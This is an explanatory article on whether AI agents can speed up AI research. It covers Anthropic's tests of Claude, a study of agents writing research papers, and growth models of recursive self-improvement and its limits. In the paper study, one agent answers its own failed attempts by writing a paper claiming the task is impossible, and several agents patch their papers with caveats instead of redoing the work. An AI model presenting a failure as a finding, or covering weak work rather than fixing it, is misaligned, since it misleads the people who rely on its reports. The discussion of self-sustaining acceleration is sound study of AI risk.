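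Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and those of the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of progress, but these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

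Anthropic expects that the true productivity gain in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate in its poll. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, also warns that accurate answers are hard to get from surveys like this one.

### Research with and without a score

Claude's clearest successes are on problems where a program can score the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model while passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training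 became 52 times as fast.

Anthropic also had Claude agents work on the safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

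Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that no program could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

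The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their early ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they gave up the more ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had to design a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. After its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

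The agents had a reviewer model that could see only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Better reviews alone would not have been enough, because the agents didn't make good use of the ones they had.

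GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one project was repeated with it in OpenAI's own coding harness, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers already doubted that runaway self-improvement was near. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Later models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra might do better.

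Anthropic argues that AI agents' weak judgement may not matter much. In its view, most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. If so, agents that are good only at this routine work could still speed up development a lot. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

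### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work run ten times as fast, while the other 40% takes as long as before. The speedup of the whole is:

$$\frac{1}{0.6/10+0.4}=\frac{1}{0.46}\approx 2.2$$

Even if the 60% took no time, the whole process would be only 2.5 times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already ran into it when Claude produced more code and human review became a bottleneck.

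Speeding up a slow part therefore helps more than speeding up the fast part again. If AI sped up half of the remaining 40% tenfold, the whole process would run 3.6 times as fast as at the start. If only 5% of the work stayed at its old speed, the process would run 6.9 times as fast. This supports another point in METR's review, that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

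Amdahl's law describes a single gain in speed. For AI to keep improving itself, a gain has to lead to further gains.

### Whether the gains can sustain themselves

Suppose an improvement to a model helps researchers find another one worth a fraction $r$ of the original. That leads to a third worth $r^2$, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total is:

$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the total gain levels off at twice the original. If $r$ is 0.9, it levels off at ten times the original. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

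Even if the gains from using AI to build the next model add up without limit, they could take a very long time to do so. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) stresses the time needed for each round of development. If every round takes a year and doubles a model's ability, ability grows very fast but never becomes infinite. It could become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds kept getting shorter, for example 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, which add up to two years. This could not happen if a training run always took at least a month.

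Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In terms of $r$, their condition is:

$$r=\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

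Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computation to reach the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The factor $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The factor $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

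To check whether the real figure is that high, they used estimates from Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4, which makes $r$ about 0.6. The loop would make a small improvement about 2.4 times as large, but it would not sustain itself.

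This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and staff time is only part of what research requires. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

The result also depends on how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, $g_A/g_R$ is about 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and it may have sped up recently. OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

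The 9% figure is therefore too uncertain to show that the loop is too weak. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Computing power, experiments and data

More agents can propose more experiments, but each experiment needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If an experiment is the only way to tell a good idea from a bad one, a shortage of chips will slow even a capable automated researcher. OpenAI expects computing power to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had far more computing power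 than in 2025.

The supply of chips is growing too, with total AI computing capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year. Better models can also bring in revenue to pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes this economic feedback alongside technical feedback, and finds that together they can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Nobody has yet established how well extra research labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to find out, which was inconclusive.

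Some improvements may also work only on a larger scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability is:

$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ is 10 and $A$ rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Past improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones, but this could be because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large models. With a fixed number of chips, they might find other kinds of improvements.

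Data could be another limit. Some researchers attribute most past progress to better data, and a developer can benefit only once from filtering out bad web pages. Others think better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage matter less. AI systems may also be able to build new exercises for reinforcement learning.

Agents could also run out of easy improvements. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. *Lossy self-improvement*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that adding agents leads to more repetition and waste. It predicts that AI will bring big changes, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

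The loop may also speed up progress in coding and mathematics, where results can often be checked quickly, without helping much with other work. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system skilled only in such fields could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and update their weights while people use them. Progress in a few fields could then quickly spread to many others.

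People can also limit the loop. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects. Anthropic expects it would slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It warns that compliance would be hard to verify, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company was ahead.
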